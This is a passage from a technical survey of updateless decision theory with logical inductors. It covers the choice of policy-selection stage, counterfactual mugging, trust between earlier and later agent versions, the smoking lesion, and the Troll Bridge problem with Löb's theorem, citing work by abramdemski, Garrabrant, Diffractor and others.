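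A policy that can imitate better ones might not do so, depending on what the agent selected at stage f(n), when its beliefs were much poorer. abramdemski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still be stable, but doubts that policy selection can provide one.

One possible policy is to wait, think for longer and choose again. In a 2019 follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, abramdemski points out that this option makes the fixed selection stage less restrictive than it looks. But the agent can use it well only if its early beliefs at least reflect how poor they are, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs at early stages. By then abramdemski had come to doubt that updatelessness made sense for logical uncertainty but still favoured it for uncertainty about the world, and admitted to being uncomfortable with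 treating the two so differently.

Lock-in can also be harmful when the early probabilities are reasonable. In *Geometric UDT* (November 2025), abramdemski describes an agent that will soon learn whether its makers value puppies or rainbows. The two are equally likely beforehand. Either way, the makers care equally about what the agent does in the actual case and what it would have done in the other case. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

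Making what the makers turn out to value is worth (90 + 100)/2 = 95 on average. Always making rainbows averages 100, because it is worth 200 in one case, where it counts twice, and nothing in the other. An updateless agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning for certain that its makers value puppies. A commenter on the essay thought this was the right answer, given the assumptions. In reply, abramdemski distinguished between makers whose preferences really are an even mixture and makers who have one true preference but don't know which.

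The essay's remedy treats the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the agent does whatever an agent that updates on evidence would do. Otherwise it follows the policy with the greatest product of the two hypotheses' gains over that fallback. The agent rejects the policy of always making rainbows because it would give the puppy hypothesis nothing, while the fallback gives that hypothesis 90. The method fails if any two hypotheses are exact opposites, because no policy can then benefit both, and the product of gains is never above zero. It also requires a prior already divided into hypotheses, and a logical inductor's early prices aren't divided this way.

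The proposal follows *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2023), which proposes a compromise in which some probabilities can change without a full update on the evidence. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues more generally that requiring consistency over time can, at the extremes, conflict with learning.

### Delegating to a later reasoner

Garrabrant attributes the difficulty to what the early agent must hand control to. In the models where updatelessness works, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observation. It can list a response to each possible observation in a table, and its later versions only look up the answer. An agent with logical uncertainty, however, becomes more capable over time. Its early version can't list responses to everything it might later work out, so it must choose a complicated program and leave decisions to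 a reasoner it doesn't understand.

Garrabrant therefore classifies logical updatelessness as a problem of "robust delegation", in which a limited agent must direct a more powerful one without losing control of it. Stability requires a single centre of control throughout. This centre must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the much more capable late agent must keep working for it.

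The self-trust property of logical inductors solves only part of this problem. It gives an agent at stage f(n) reason to rely on the later prices P_n for matters of fact, such as a digit of pi, but no similar reason to let the later agent act on its own judgement. In counterfactual mugging, the early agent can accept that the later price of the digit will be more accurate and still want the later agent to pay. The policy therefore has to use the later agent's knowledge while following the early agent's preference about whether to pay.

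The 2025 work by Demski and colleagues is about this kind of trust. One version of an agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them has no motive to change them later. The first theorem concerns version 1.1 of updateless decision theory and assumes that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another behaves identically without it and has the same expected payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

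Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because version 1.1 makes one large choice at the start and no version of the agent has to trust another. They want theorems that satisfy what they call the Vingean Principle, which requires an agent to be able to trust a later agent whose actions it can't predict. Their main theorem applies to version 1.0, which chooses each response separately. The agent knows that its other responses come from the same decision rule but doesn't know what they are. Under several assumptions, it again never strictly prefers to modify itself.

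Some of the assumptions are restrictive. A self-modification may change only one response, for example, and may not force further modifications. The most demanding assumption is that the agent's expectation for "whatever my rule picks as best" is at least as high as its expectation for the best specific choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it nearly violates their own principle. (An unsigned, undated working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, proposes replacing it with an error that averages out to zero over time.)

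These theorems use a single fixed probability distribution, so they leave out the growth in reasoning power that worried Garrabrant. The paper takes up logical inductors only in its last section, as a conjecture. It argues that a good theory would let later information make up for bad early beliefs, unless there was a reason not to use that information. To show when such a reason exists, it modifies counterfactual mugging so that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

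After ten heads in ten practice tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 11/12. That is above 10/11, so paying is no longer worthwhile if Omega bases its reward on what the agent does after seeing those particular tosses. If Omega instead averages the agent's behaviour over all possible practice results, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay. An updateless agent thus uses the evidence exactly when Omega's reasoning takes it into account.

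To apply this to an inductor, one must first define what counts as an observation when the agent is only thinking. Demski and colleagues propose the complete list of the agent's prices. A sentence stating this list is far longer than any the inductor has properly priced, so an early stage has no useful expectations about how to respond to it. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian Logical Induction" supplies prices for these long sentences. Conditional on tomorrow's list being Q, today's price of φ must equal its price in Q, and today's unconditional price must be the average over all possible lists. Revising the prices is then an ordinary case of conditioning. For example, if φ's price is 0.5 today, it might be 0.8 or 0.2 tomorrow with equal probability.

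These rules also permit an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Any actual change would then have probability zero, so the rules are too weak by themselves. An updateless agent also needs sensible prices for what would follow if it responded to a given list with a given action. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further coherence requirements, such as requiring the expectation of a sum to equal the sum of the expectations, would be enough for a theorem. Earlier work by Demski and Martín Soto defined an updateless theory for logical inductors, but the paper calls that theory not very good, and it led to no such theorem.

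Garrabrant's problem therefore remains open. In January 2026, Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* described a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The second paper gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, whereas the first had a separate class of self-modifying actions that always worked. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, Demski has since given updateless decision theory lower priority. The newer work no longer requires agents to be updateless. It examines when one logical inductor, representing human scientific and philosophical progress, should trust another that represents the progress of AI.

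## How early the stage should be

The results for policy selection describe what the agent does in the long run, and they hold for many choices of f. For a particular problem, the agent needs a stage late enough that prices are sensible and early enough that the inductor hasn't yet settled the decisive fact, but the method doesn't specify which stage that is.

### Too early

No fixed stage has guaranteed quality, because a logical inductor remains one after someone replaces its prices at finitely many stages. For markets that price only finitely many sentences above zero at each stage, as the standard algorithm does, this can be shown by contradiction. Suppose someone replaces the prices through stage 14 with nonsense, and a trader exploits the resulting market. A second trader, in the original market, could place no orders until stage 15 and then copy the first trader, using a stored list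 of the nonsense prices wherever the first trader's orders depend on them. The two markets have the same prices from stage 15 on, so the two traders make the same trades from then on. Their totals differ only by the bounded amount the first trader gained or lost in the first 14 stages. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

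As an example of a selection function, abramdemski offers f(n) = log n. With natural logarithms rounded to the nearest whole number, the agent chooses its policy for problem 1,000,000 at stage 14 and doesn't reach stage 15 until nearly problem 2,000,000. The nonsense prices could therefore determine the policy for every problem up to that point, and the inductor would still satisfy the criterion.

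Even without sabotage, stage 14 is of little use for comparing policies. In the standard algorithm, only the first 14 traders have started to trade. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, so those traders may not yet trade any sentence that names it. If "the agent uses policy p in problem 1,000,000" has a price of zero for every p, the convention for conditioning on a sentence with price zero gives every policy an expected payoff of 1, so all the policies tie.

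This is why the algorithm's query is about an unspecified x with the same selection stage, and why abramdemski assumes traders with exponential running time. That assumption also changes what a stage number means. *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes* proves that a sparse subsequence of an ordinary inductor's stages forms an inductor that exponential-time traders cannot exploit. Stage 14 of the new inductor is a stage of the ordinary one numbered at least in the hundreds of millions. "Log n" therefore doesn't specify how much thinking precedes the choice without also specifying which traders cannot exploit the inductor.

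Stuart Armstrong asked whether an agent could look for problems like counterfactual mugging at the very beginning and decide then how to respond. abramdemski replied that the agent's initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise such problems or to work out a response.

Early beliefs can also give too much weight to strange possibilities. *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* warns that an updateless agent with a broad prior may end up obeying the commands of imaginary gods. Suppose an early stage puts a price of 0.001 on the claim that a god gives $1,000,000 to agents who refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The claim adds $1,000 to the value of refusing, while paying is worth $45, so the agent chooses to refuse. At a later stage the price might be one in a billion, and the claim would add only a tenth of a cent, but the agent has already made its choice.

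A commenter asked whether this problem is specific to updateless agents. An ordinary Bayesian agent might start out convinced that an otherwise inactive god will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. The comparison holds as long as no evidence about the god turns up. If evidence against the god turns up, the ordinary agent starts eating apples, but an agent with a fixed policy changes its behaviour only if the policy provides for that.

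### Too late

If the policy is selected at a late stage, the inductor's prices may already reflect the fact the agent was not supposed to know. In the price history for a binary digit of pi, the price of "the digit is 1" had reached 0.96 by stage 2,000,000, so a policy of paying Omega was no longer worth choosing.

An inductor can use a pattern to predict a fact long before anyone could compute it. In the earlier example, the slow program S takes 10^49 steps on input 50, but the inductor was confident by stage 50 that the output was even. If Omega used the parity of such outputs as its coin, the selection stage would have to come before the inductor learned the pattern, which might be very early.

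A moderately slow function f doesn't permanently prevent the inductor from learning patterns. Suppose f(n) is the fourth root of n, and a program can quickly write down a sequence of true sentences, one for each problem. It can also quickly write down only those numbered 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. By the theorem about such sequences, the price of sentence m^4 at stage m approaches 1 as m grows, and stage m is the selection stage for problem m^4. If f is a logarithm, the inductor still learns the pattern along problems 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because 2^m has only m + 1 binary digits and a program can therefore write down the sentences for those problems quickly.

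According to the essay on policy selection, a slower-growing f keeps easier logical coins open at the selection stage, but the agent takes longer to converge to reasonable policies and has to accept what abramdemski calls "crazier possibilities". The table shows how large the effect can be under two invented assumptions: the quickest trader to attempt a coin has m² steps at stage m, and prices become dependable at stage 1,000.

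| f(n) | Selection stage for problem 1,000,000 | A coin is still open there if it takes more than | First problem with a dependable selection stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 steps | 1,000,000 |
| Fourth root of n | 32 | about 1,000 steps | 10^12 |
| Natural logarithm of n | 14 | about 200 steps | about 10^434 |

Some problems are less sensitive to f than others. In Agent Simulates Predictor, deciding early to one-box makes the agent richer in its actual situation, so any stage well before the predictor's will do if its prices are sensible. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying benefits only a version of the agent that got the other digit, so the policy's value depends on the digit's price at the selection stage. *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a 2018 essay by abramdemski, calls the first kind of case "all-upside" and the second "mixed-upside". In the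 discussion below the essay, abramdemski sees no clear line between being too updateless and not updateless enough.

The example there is a coin that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. It is unclear how many facts about primes the agent should use before deciding whether to accept the gamble. To put figures on this, take a number close to 10^100. Omega asks for $10 if the number is composite, and pays $1,000 if it is prime and the agent would have paid on a composite. About one number in 230 of that size is prime, and simple checks change the odds:

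| What the agent has found out | Probability that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.43% | −$5.61 |
| It is odd | 0.87% | −$1.23 |
| It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 1.63% | $6.45 |
| It is not divisible by any prime below 100 | 3.61% | $26.46 |
| It fails Fermat's test, which no prime fails | 0 | −$10.00 |

With more checking, the decision changes from refusing to paying, then back to refusing. The reasoning in every row is sound, so requiring sound reasoning doesn't determine which row to choose.

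An agent may also be unable to tell whether it has stopped early enough. One commenter on the essay models counterfactual mugging with an agent that searches short proofs, a predictor that searches medium-length proofs, and a coin that takes a long proof to determine. The agent pays because it can prove that paying costs 100 if the coin lands one way and earns 10,000 if it lands the other. But it can't work out what would happen if it refused, because it can't rule out a medium-length proof that the coin landed on the winning side. With such a proof, the predictor could trivially prove that the agent would have paid if the coin had landed on the losing side, and it would reward every agent. An agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard to determine. A reply suggests that a logical inductor could learn from experience, or from assumptions in cryptography,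 that certain coins are hard. This would help with familiar kinds of coin, but it again depends on how good the early beliefs are.

Another commenter proposed using the predictor's ignorance instead of the agent's. The agent would model how Omega chose which mathematical fact to ask about, and take its probabilities from that model. abramdemski replied that some of these gambles are bad deals. An agent shouldn't give up $10 for $1,000,000 in a world it finds incredibly unlikely just because Omega considered that world likely. The commenter came to agree for absurd claims like "the second prime number is 4", but how Omega chooses the statement still matters. If Omega searches for complicated false statements, an agent should refuse to pay even if it is unsure about them. If Omega is equally likely to pick true statements, a policy of paying could do well on average.

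### Going back to a prior

An updateless agent with an ordinary prior doesn't have to choose a stage. Garrabrant considered whether a universal inductor could provide such a prior for logic. One part of the agent would prove logical facts, and the other would choose a policy for responding to whatever the first part proves, comparing policies by their expected payoff under a universal inductor. Such an inductor has no information that it is dealing with arithmetic, so one might expect it to leave the digits of pi uncertain however long it runs.

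This fails because, as Garrabrant found, an inductor can be ignorant of the theory without being ignorant of what computations return. Suppose the agent conditions the inductor on the first million binary digits of pi. A program that departs from pi at a particular place near the trillionth digit typically needs about 40 more bits than one that prints pi forever, because it must also specify the place. If each extra bit halves the probability, the odds against a departure at that place are about a trillion to one.

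*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, works out what an agent using such an inductor does in counterfactual mugging. Omega pays $2 if a distant digit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if the digit were 0. An advanced inductor, given enough early digits, is nearly certain of the distant one. If that digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth almost $2, because the agent expects never to have to pay, so it adopts the policy and collects the reward. If the digit is 0, the policy is worth about −$1, so the agent refuses and loses nothing.

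The natural objection is that Omega asks what the agent would do in a world where the digit is different. In that world the agent's own calculation of the digit should come out differently too, so the agent would believe the digit was 0 and refuse. Omega would foresee this and pay nothing.

Diffractor replies that such a world can't be cleanly specified for an inductor. The inductor's traders include every efficient program, and they compute digits of pi in many ways. Some use known formulas, and others use formulas that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, estimate digits by random sampling, or check their own work and report an error if any step changes. To change one digit consistently, Omega would have to change all these results, then everything connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics.

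Omega could instead change only the calculations it recognises. Suppose the digit is really 1, and inductors A and B both assign this a probability close to 1. The wealthiest traders in A compute pi in ways that Omega doesn't recognise, while those in B use methods it does. In Omega's altered world, A still assigns high probability to the digit being 1, so an agent using A would pay, but B assigns high probability to 0, so an agent using B would refuse. Omega therefore rewards only the agent that uses A. Diffractor considers the problem unfair because it rewards agents for how they calculate rather than how they act.

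This argument is against complete updatelessness about mathematics. It is weaker against policy selection, at least when Omega makes its forecast from early prices and so doesn't have to alter any mathematics. Diffractor accepts that policy selection can handle sufficiently hard coins, though not in a principled way. But the variety of traders complicates the choice of f. If traders reach the digit by different routes and at different speeds, the inductor has no single moment of discovery, and f(n) can come after some traders have found the digit but before market prices reflect it.

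### What the predictor holds fixed

Diffractor also gives a reason for an agent to learn some things before it chooses a policy. Omega again pays $2 if a bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if the bit were 0. This time the agent can first look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the main bit 75% of the time.

Without looking, the agent does best by always paying, which is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it looks and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so it should refuse. Looking raises the average payoff to 0.5 × $1.25 = $0.625.

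The calculation assumes that the auxiliary bit has the same value in Omega's hypothetical as in reality. Omega might instead imagine a 0 for the main bit and suppose that the auxiliary bit was 0 as well. The four possible policies then have different values:

| Policy | Auxiliary bit stays the same | Auxiliary bit is 0 in the hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 | −$0.125 |
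| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −$0.125 | $0.625 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent that decides whether to pay after seeing the bit earns $0.625 on average in the first case. In the second, it refuses whatever it sees and earns nothing.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* generalises the example with a standard result about the value of information. If the predictor's hypothetical leaves some information unchanged, learning it for free before choosing a policy never lowers the expected payoff. The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite cover logical inductors. But the result suggests that an agent should learn everything the predictor holds fixed before choosing a policy for the rest.

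A selection stage generally can't separate facts in this way. Suppose the main bit takes 10^6 steps to compute and the auxiliary bit takes 10^10. If traders have m² steps at stage m, they can compute the main bit from stage 1,000 and the auxiliary bit only from stage 100,000, so there is no stage at which the auxiliary bit is known and the main bit isn't. With only one auxiliary bit this does no harm, because an early selector can choose the policy "pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1" and get the bit from later prices. With hundreds of relevant facts, the selector can't compare all the possible policies, and it would help to have learned the harmless facts first.

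### Several selection stages

An agent could also spread the choice over several stages. *Predictable Exploration* had mentioned a hierarchy in which the agent decides how to decide how to decide, but pointed out that someone would still have to specify the earliest stage to trust with any power. According to the essay, the aim is to make each decision at the earliest stage that can make it sensibly, though it is unclear what "sensibly" should mean.

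Richard Ngo later suggested a version of this in a comment on abramdemski's essay. The inductor's beliefs at stage f(f(n)) would determine how to use its beliefs at stage f(n), which would in turn determine how to choose an action from P_n. Ngo proposed this only for large enough n, and n would have to be very large. With natural logarithms, the procedure for problem 1,000,000 would start at stage 3. For it to start at stage 14, the problem's number would need more than 300,000 digits.

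abramdemski replied that it would be better in principle to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction are harmful. An AI that is too updateless can hand control to entities that people don't think exist. One that is not updateless enough can miss out on cooperation with similar reasoners it will never meet, each cooperating because the others reason the same way.

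Martín Soto replied that he and Demski had tried some extra levels and that it is easy to imagine cases where they help. Each level adds some protection against learning a fact too soon, but the first selector then works with even worse beliefs, and the question of how fast f should grow remains. Soto considers the general problem unsolvable, because choosing a stage at which the inductor has learned enough but not too much requires already knowing which information it should learn. Finding that out takes either luck or a great deal of thought, which means learning the information.

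Soto allows that some choices of f may work well on the problems that agents meet. This would be an empirical finding about those problems, much as a prior can suit one world and not another. In the essay, abramdemski would be surprised by a principled way to find the right stage, but also if there were nothing formal to say about it.

### Beliefs that answer later questions

One problem with early stages is that they have no prices for most of the sentences a later agent cares about. An ordinary inductor's beliefs at a given stage work like a table with a limited number of entries, and an early table is too small to list the exponentially many questions of the form "what happens if the agent takes action A in situation h?" In 2024, Diffractor addressed this in a version of updateless decision theory called UDT1.01, which replaces the table with an algorithm. A later agent can use the algorithm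 to work out what the early beliefs about a new question would have been.

Answering a question takes computing time, which could add knowledge that the early beliefs were supposed to lack. Diffractor calls this computation smuggling. Suppose Omega's coin is the parity of the trillionth decimal digit of pi. If the early algorithm could run without a time limit, it would compute the digit and refuse to pay. UDT1.01 therefore limits the extra time to an amount proportional to the length of the question. If the limit is one second for each digit in the position number, the algorithm gets 13 seconds for the trillionth digit of pi and 16 for the quadrillionth. Both times are far too short to compute the digit, so the agent still pays.

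The limit also gives sensible results for easy coins. If Omega's coin is the parity of 206,892,346, the algorithm can determine that the number is even as soon as it has read it, and the agent keeps its money. But the result can depend on wording. If Omega writes "billionth" as a sum of a billion ones, the question is long enough to give the algorithm time to compute the digit. Diffractor accepts this, because the agent then needs about as long to find the answer as Omega needed to ask.

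Ordinary inductors can't answer questions in this way. A trader's orders for one sentence may depend on the price of any other, so the prices have to be found together. With infinitely many possible questions, checking that a trader stays within its budget would also be impossible. Diffractor solves this by picturing a hotel with infinitely many floors, in which each sentence has a room on the floor that matches its length. Traders carry their money up from the ground floor. On each floor, they can use only prices from that floor or lower ones, at the current stage or earlier. To find the price of a sentence, the algorithm only has to solve finitely many problems of finite size, and it can check how much money each trader has brought to that sentence's floor.

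These restrictions prevent a trader from using the price of a long sentence to correct that of a much shorter one, which blocks some of the usual arguments that the prices must be consistent. Prices for very long sentences are also hard to keep accurate. A trader that goes up to a very high floor has to wait until a correspondingly late stage to get its money back, so it can trade only rarely. Diffractor is fairly confident that, for any constant c, sentences of length up to c × n eventually have good prices at stage n, but expects early beliefs about much longer sentences to be worthless.

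An agent that always deferred to its early beliefs would therefore sometimes defer to worthless ones. UDT1.01 includes a measure of how much an early version of the agent expects a later decision to affect it. If the early versions expect almost no effect, the agent can ignore them and consult a later version. The stage would then vary with the decision, so no one would have to fix f in advance. But the method requires the early versions not to exaggerate how much distant decisions affect them. A logical inductor can't ensure this, because traders can push a price to an extreme with very small bets. Diffractor suggests an auction, in which a trader would have to put up a significant amount of money to claim that a decision matters, but hasn't worked out how to build one into the inductor.

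## Failures that remain at every stage

Even at a well-chosen stage, an inductor's conditional prices only describe which facts tend to go together. An agent that uses them as counterfactuals needs to know which facts depend on which, and facts can go together without either depending on the other.

### Facts with a common source

Let C be the sentence "the N-th binary digit of pi is 1", which is still open at stage k and has a price of 0.5. Two programs compute and print this digit, but each prints the wrong digit for about one position in ten, and neither uses the other's output. Let A be "the first program prints 1" and B be "the second program prints 1". Given the truth value of C, A and B each match it independently with probability 0.9.

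If the digit is 1, both programs print 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9. If it is 0, they both do so with probability 0.1 × 0.1. Therefore

P_k(A and B) = 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41

The price of A is 0.5 and the price of "A and B" is 0.41, so P_k(B given A) is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. But if someone edited the first program to make it print 1, the second would run exactly as before, and B would still have a probability of 0.5.

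The mistake can't be detected from the prices of A, B and their combinations, because those prices would be the same if the second program copied the first one's output and got it wrong 18% of the time. In that case, editing the first program really would raise the probability of B to 0.82.

The correlation disappears once C is settled. B then has a probability of 0.9 if the digit is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0, whether or not A is true. Conditioning then correctly implies that the first program makes no difference to the second. So a stage is suitable only if it comes after C is settled and before A is.

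There may be no stage at which the digit is computable but the first program's output is not. Suppose the digit takes 1,000,500 steps to compute, the first program's output takes 100 steps more, and the quickest trader has m² steps at stage m. That trader has 1,000,000 steps at stage 1,000 and 1,002,001 at stage 1,001, so both facts become computable at stage 1,001. The order can also be reversed, as it was for the program that prints "even" or "odd".

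For an agent choosing an action, this is the Smoking Lesion problem. A lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Let C be "the agent has the lesion", A "the agent smokes" and B "the agent gets cancer", with the same probabilities as before. If smoking is worth 1 and cancer costs 10, the expected payoffs are:

| How the agent evaluates smoking | Smoke | Abstain |
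|---|---|---|
| Conditioning while C is open | −7.2 | −1.8 |
| Changing the action alone | −4 | −5 |
| Conditioning once C is known to be true | −8 | −9 |
| Conditioning once C is known to be false | 0 | −1 |

Only the first row recommends abstaining, and it does so because abstaining would be good news about the lesion.

Exploration is a partial remedy. *Musings on Exploration* points out how much randomised controlled trials help in finding causes, and an exploring agent runs something like such a trial on itself. If its exploratory choices are independent of the lesion, the probability of cancer given that it smokes while exploring is 0.5. But to get this figure, the agent has to condition on exploring as well as on smoking. If it explores 1% of the time and smokes half of those times, the probability of cancer given smoking alone falls only from 0.82 to about 0.817. Exploration also applies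 only to the agent's own actions, so it doesn't help with the two programs that print a digit of pi.

### The tickle defence

Some defenders of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by conditioning on it, deny that a reflective agent would ever face the situation in the table's first row. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger recounts how Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells argued that the theory can take account of causal concerns while the agent deliberates.

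Their argument is called the "tickle" defence. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, the tickle, which the agent notices before it decides. Once the agent has taken the urge into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. If the urge matches the lesion with probability 0.9, an agent with the urge expects cancer with probability 0.82 whether or not it smokes. Smoking is then worth −7.2 and abstaining −8.2, so it smokes.

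In terms of stages, an agent that knows its own reasons has already settled the common source, or at least the part of it that influences the action. But it must not have settled the action yet, so it can't have worked out everything that follows from those reasons. The defence therefore needs a stage at which the agent knows the reasons it is about to weigh but not which action it will choose. That seems realistic when the urge is easy to notice and the deliberation is long.

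It is less realistic to assume that the agents in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* know their own urges, since they have no access to their own source code. One part of each agent holds its beliefs, which don't include what the agent wants. Another part combines those beliefs with the agent's goals to evaluate actions. If a lesion affected such an agent's goals, its beliefs could not account for the urge beforehand, so its choice would still be evidence about the lesion.

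### Whether there is a further fact

abramdemski, who thinks that no stage supplies the correct functional form, has a more radical reply, which is that conditioning leaves out no further fact about dependence. On this view, the price of 0.82 at stage k and the price of 0.9 or 0.1 after C is settled are what reasoners with different amounts of knowledge should expect.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a 2021 essay by abramdemski, uses a betting argument to support tying counterfactuals to conditional probability. If an agent's expectations about what an action would cause differ from its expectations conditional on the action, someone can sell the agent a set of bets that is sure to lose money.

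The essay also covers what an agent could learn about dependence from experience. Consider Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box, a possible $10 in the large one and a perfect predictor. Some traders hold that the contents don't depend on the choice. If the probability of one-boxing is 0.5, they value one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. Other traders hold that the prediction follows the choice, so they value one-boxing at $10 and two-boxing at $1.

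Suppose the agent one-boxes and gets 10. If the market trades shares in what two-boxing *would* have paid, the dominant first group now values those shares at 11, and no observation ever corrects this. The second group probably loses whatever it bet on a value of 1, even though it was right about the action taken. A conditional bet on two-boxing would have been void. abramdemski considers it a fault for an agent to be unable to learn in this way, though the essay leaves the details to be checked.

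The reply is harder to accept for the two programs, because anyone could edit the first program and see that the second still printed the same thing. abramdemski could answer that the result of this experiment is also a conditional probability, given that someone edited the program. Then the disagreement between 0.82 and 0.5 is about which condition to use for the counterfactual, and choosing a stage doesn't settle that.

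### The troll and Löb's theorem

Exploration can separate an action from its usual causes, but it fails when exploring has consequences of its own. In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it because of exploration. In the policy selection essay's version, staying is worth 5, crossing because of exploration is worth 0, and crossing otherwise is worth 10.

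An agent that starts out pessimistic about the bridge crosses only when it explores. It gets 0 every time, which seems to confirm its pessimism. This failure comes from unlucky initial beliefs, but according to an argument that abramdemski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, an agent that starts out optimistic eventually stops crossing too.

The argument uses Löb's theorem, which applies to Peano arithmetic and to stronger theories with a computable list of axioms. If such a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it proves φ.

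To see why, suppose the theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ", and take a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Within the theory, assume that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then φ" is provable, and so is "L is provable", because a proof can be checked mechanically. So φ is provable, and therefore true by the starting assumption. This argument proves "if L is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to L, so the theory proves L. Since that proof can also be checked mechanically, the theory proves "L is provable", and therefore proves φ.

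For Troll Bridge, let φ_n be the sentence "if the agent crosses in problem n, its payoff is 0". The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose the deductive process has a proof of φ_n by the selection stage f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then either it is exploring, or the policy it judged best told it to cross.
3. Given the proof, the prices at stage f(n) make crossing worth about 0 and staying worth 5. If n is large enough for those prices to be nearly consistent, the policy judged best is to stay.
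4. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0.
5. So if φ_n has a proof by stage f(n), then φ_n is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, φ_n is provable for every large enough n.

The inductor can check whether n is large enough by testing how consistent its prices are at stage f(n). Once it finds the proof, the agent crosses only when exploring. The sentence φ_n is then true, but only because the agent believes it. An agent that crossed by default would get 10 whenever it wasn't exploring.

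### Why a slower f only delays the failure

A slowly growing f delays discovery of the Troll Bridge proof, just as it keeps a digit of pi undecided in counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, however, each new problem can involve a harder digit, so the selection stage can always be too early to settle it. In Troll Bridge, one general argument covers every large n, and its length is fixed apart from a short step that applies it to the particular case.

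Suppose the general proof has a million characters, the deductive process finds proofs of up to m characters by stage m, and f(n) is the natural logarithm of n. The proof is then available at the selection stage once n has about 434,000 digits, and it remains available for every later problem. Any other f that grows without limit also reaches the proof eventually. If f stopped growing before reaching a million, the agent would never find the proof, but its policies would always be based on the same early prices.

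### Christiano's doubt

abramdemski was fairly sure of the conclusion but had not checked the proof in detail. In a comment, Paul Christiano, another researcher, doubted the argument and urged care with both Löb's theorem and the phrase "sufficiently large". Christiano suggested testing it on an inductor in which one trader starts with 90% of the money and is determined to make the agent cross. If that trader could keep the expected payoff of crossing high in spite of a proof, step 3 would fail.

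abramdemski replied that it depends on how the inductor treats proofs. In a version whose prices jump to 1 as soon as a sentence is proved, a proof that crossing is bad would wipe out the wealthy trader at once, and step 3 would hold. abramdemski expected much the same from an inductor that merely comes to believe proved sentences quickly, but could see how the difference might block the argument.

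Diffractor followed this up in *Passing Troll Bridge* (February 2018) and concluded that an agent using the version with jumping prices probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard algorithm seems to allow the same failure for a less obvious reason. Its budgets limit only what a trader can lose. Once φ is proved, no remaining world makes shares in φ worthless, so buying them carries no risk and the limit no longer applies. A trader with one dollar can wait for the proof and then order as many shares as it can name. That number can grow double-exponentially with the stage, which makes the order far larger than anything the wealthy trader can counter it with.

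According to Diffractor, this loophole also invalidates the proof that different inductors can lead the five-and-ten agent to different actions. A wealthy trader may bet heavily that taking 10 leads to disaster, but a small trader can overwhelm those bets once a proof appears that it doesn't. Diffractor strongly suspects that changing the order in which proofs appear could make any given inductor lead the agent to either choice.

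### Getting across with smaller bets

To close the loophole, Diffractor limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, based on its budget and past results. An "enforcer" trader then keeps the agent crossing. In this version, staying is worth 0.5, a safe crossing is worth 1, and an explosion is worth 0. The enforcer buys shares in a successful crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and it commits its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has money left, the expected payoff of crossing stays at 0.505 or more, so the agent prefers to cross.

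The other traders can lower the price only by selling these shares to the enforcer for at most 51 cents each. The shares usually pay a dollar, because the agent usually crosses safely, so the sellers lose money on average. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer be enough to change the agent's action. The argument for "if φ_n has a proof, then φ_n is true" therefore fails, and Löb's theorem can't be applied.

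The result relies on an unproved step, similar to the classical theorem that a gambler who keeps playing at unfavourable odds goes broke. Diffractor is extremely confident that, if the enforcer starts with enough money, the other traders will very probably never catch up with it. The order of proofs also matters, because if explosions were proved promptly and safe crossings only at rare intervals, the enforcer could run out of money before its winning bets paid out.

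The modified market is also not quite a logical inductor. Its prices for proved sentences approach 1 too slowly, so an efficient trader can exploit it with rapidly increasing bets on those sentences. But Diffractor reports that all the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues still hold, because the traders in their proofs either keep their bets small or can be changed to do so.

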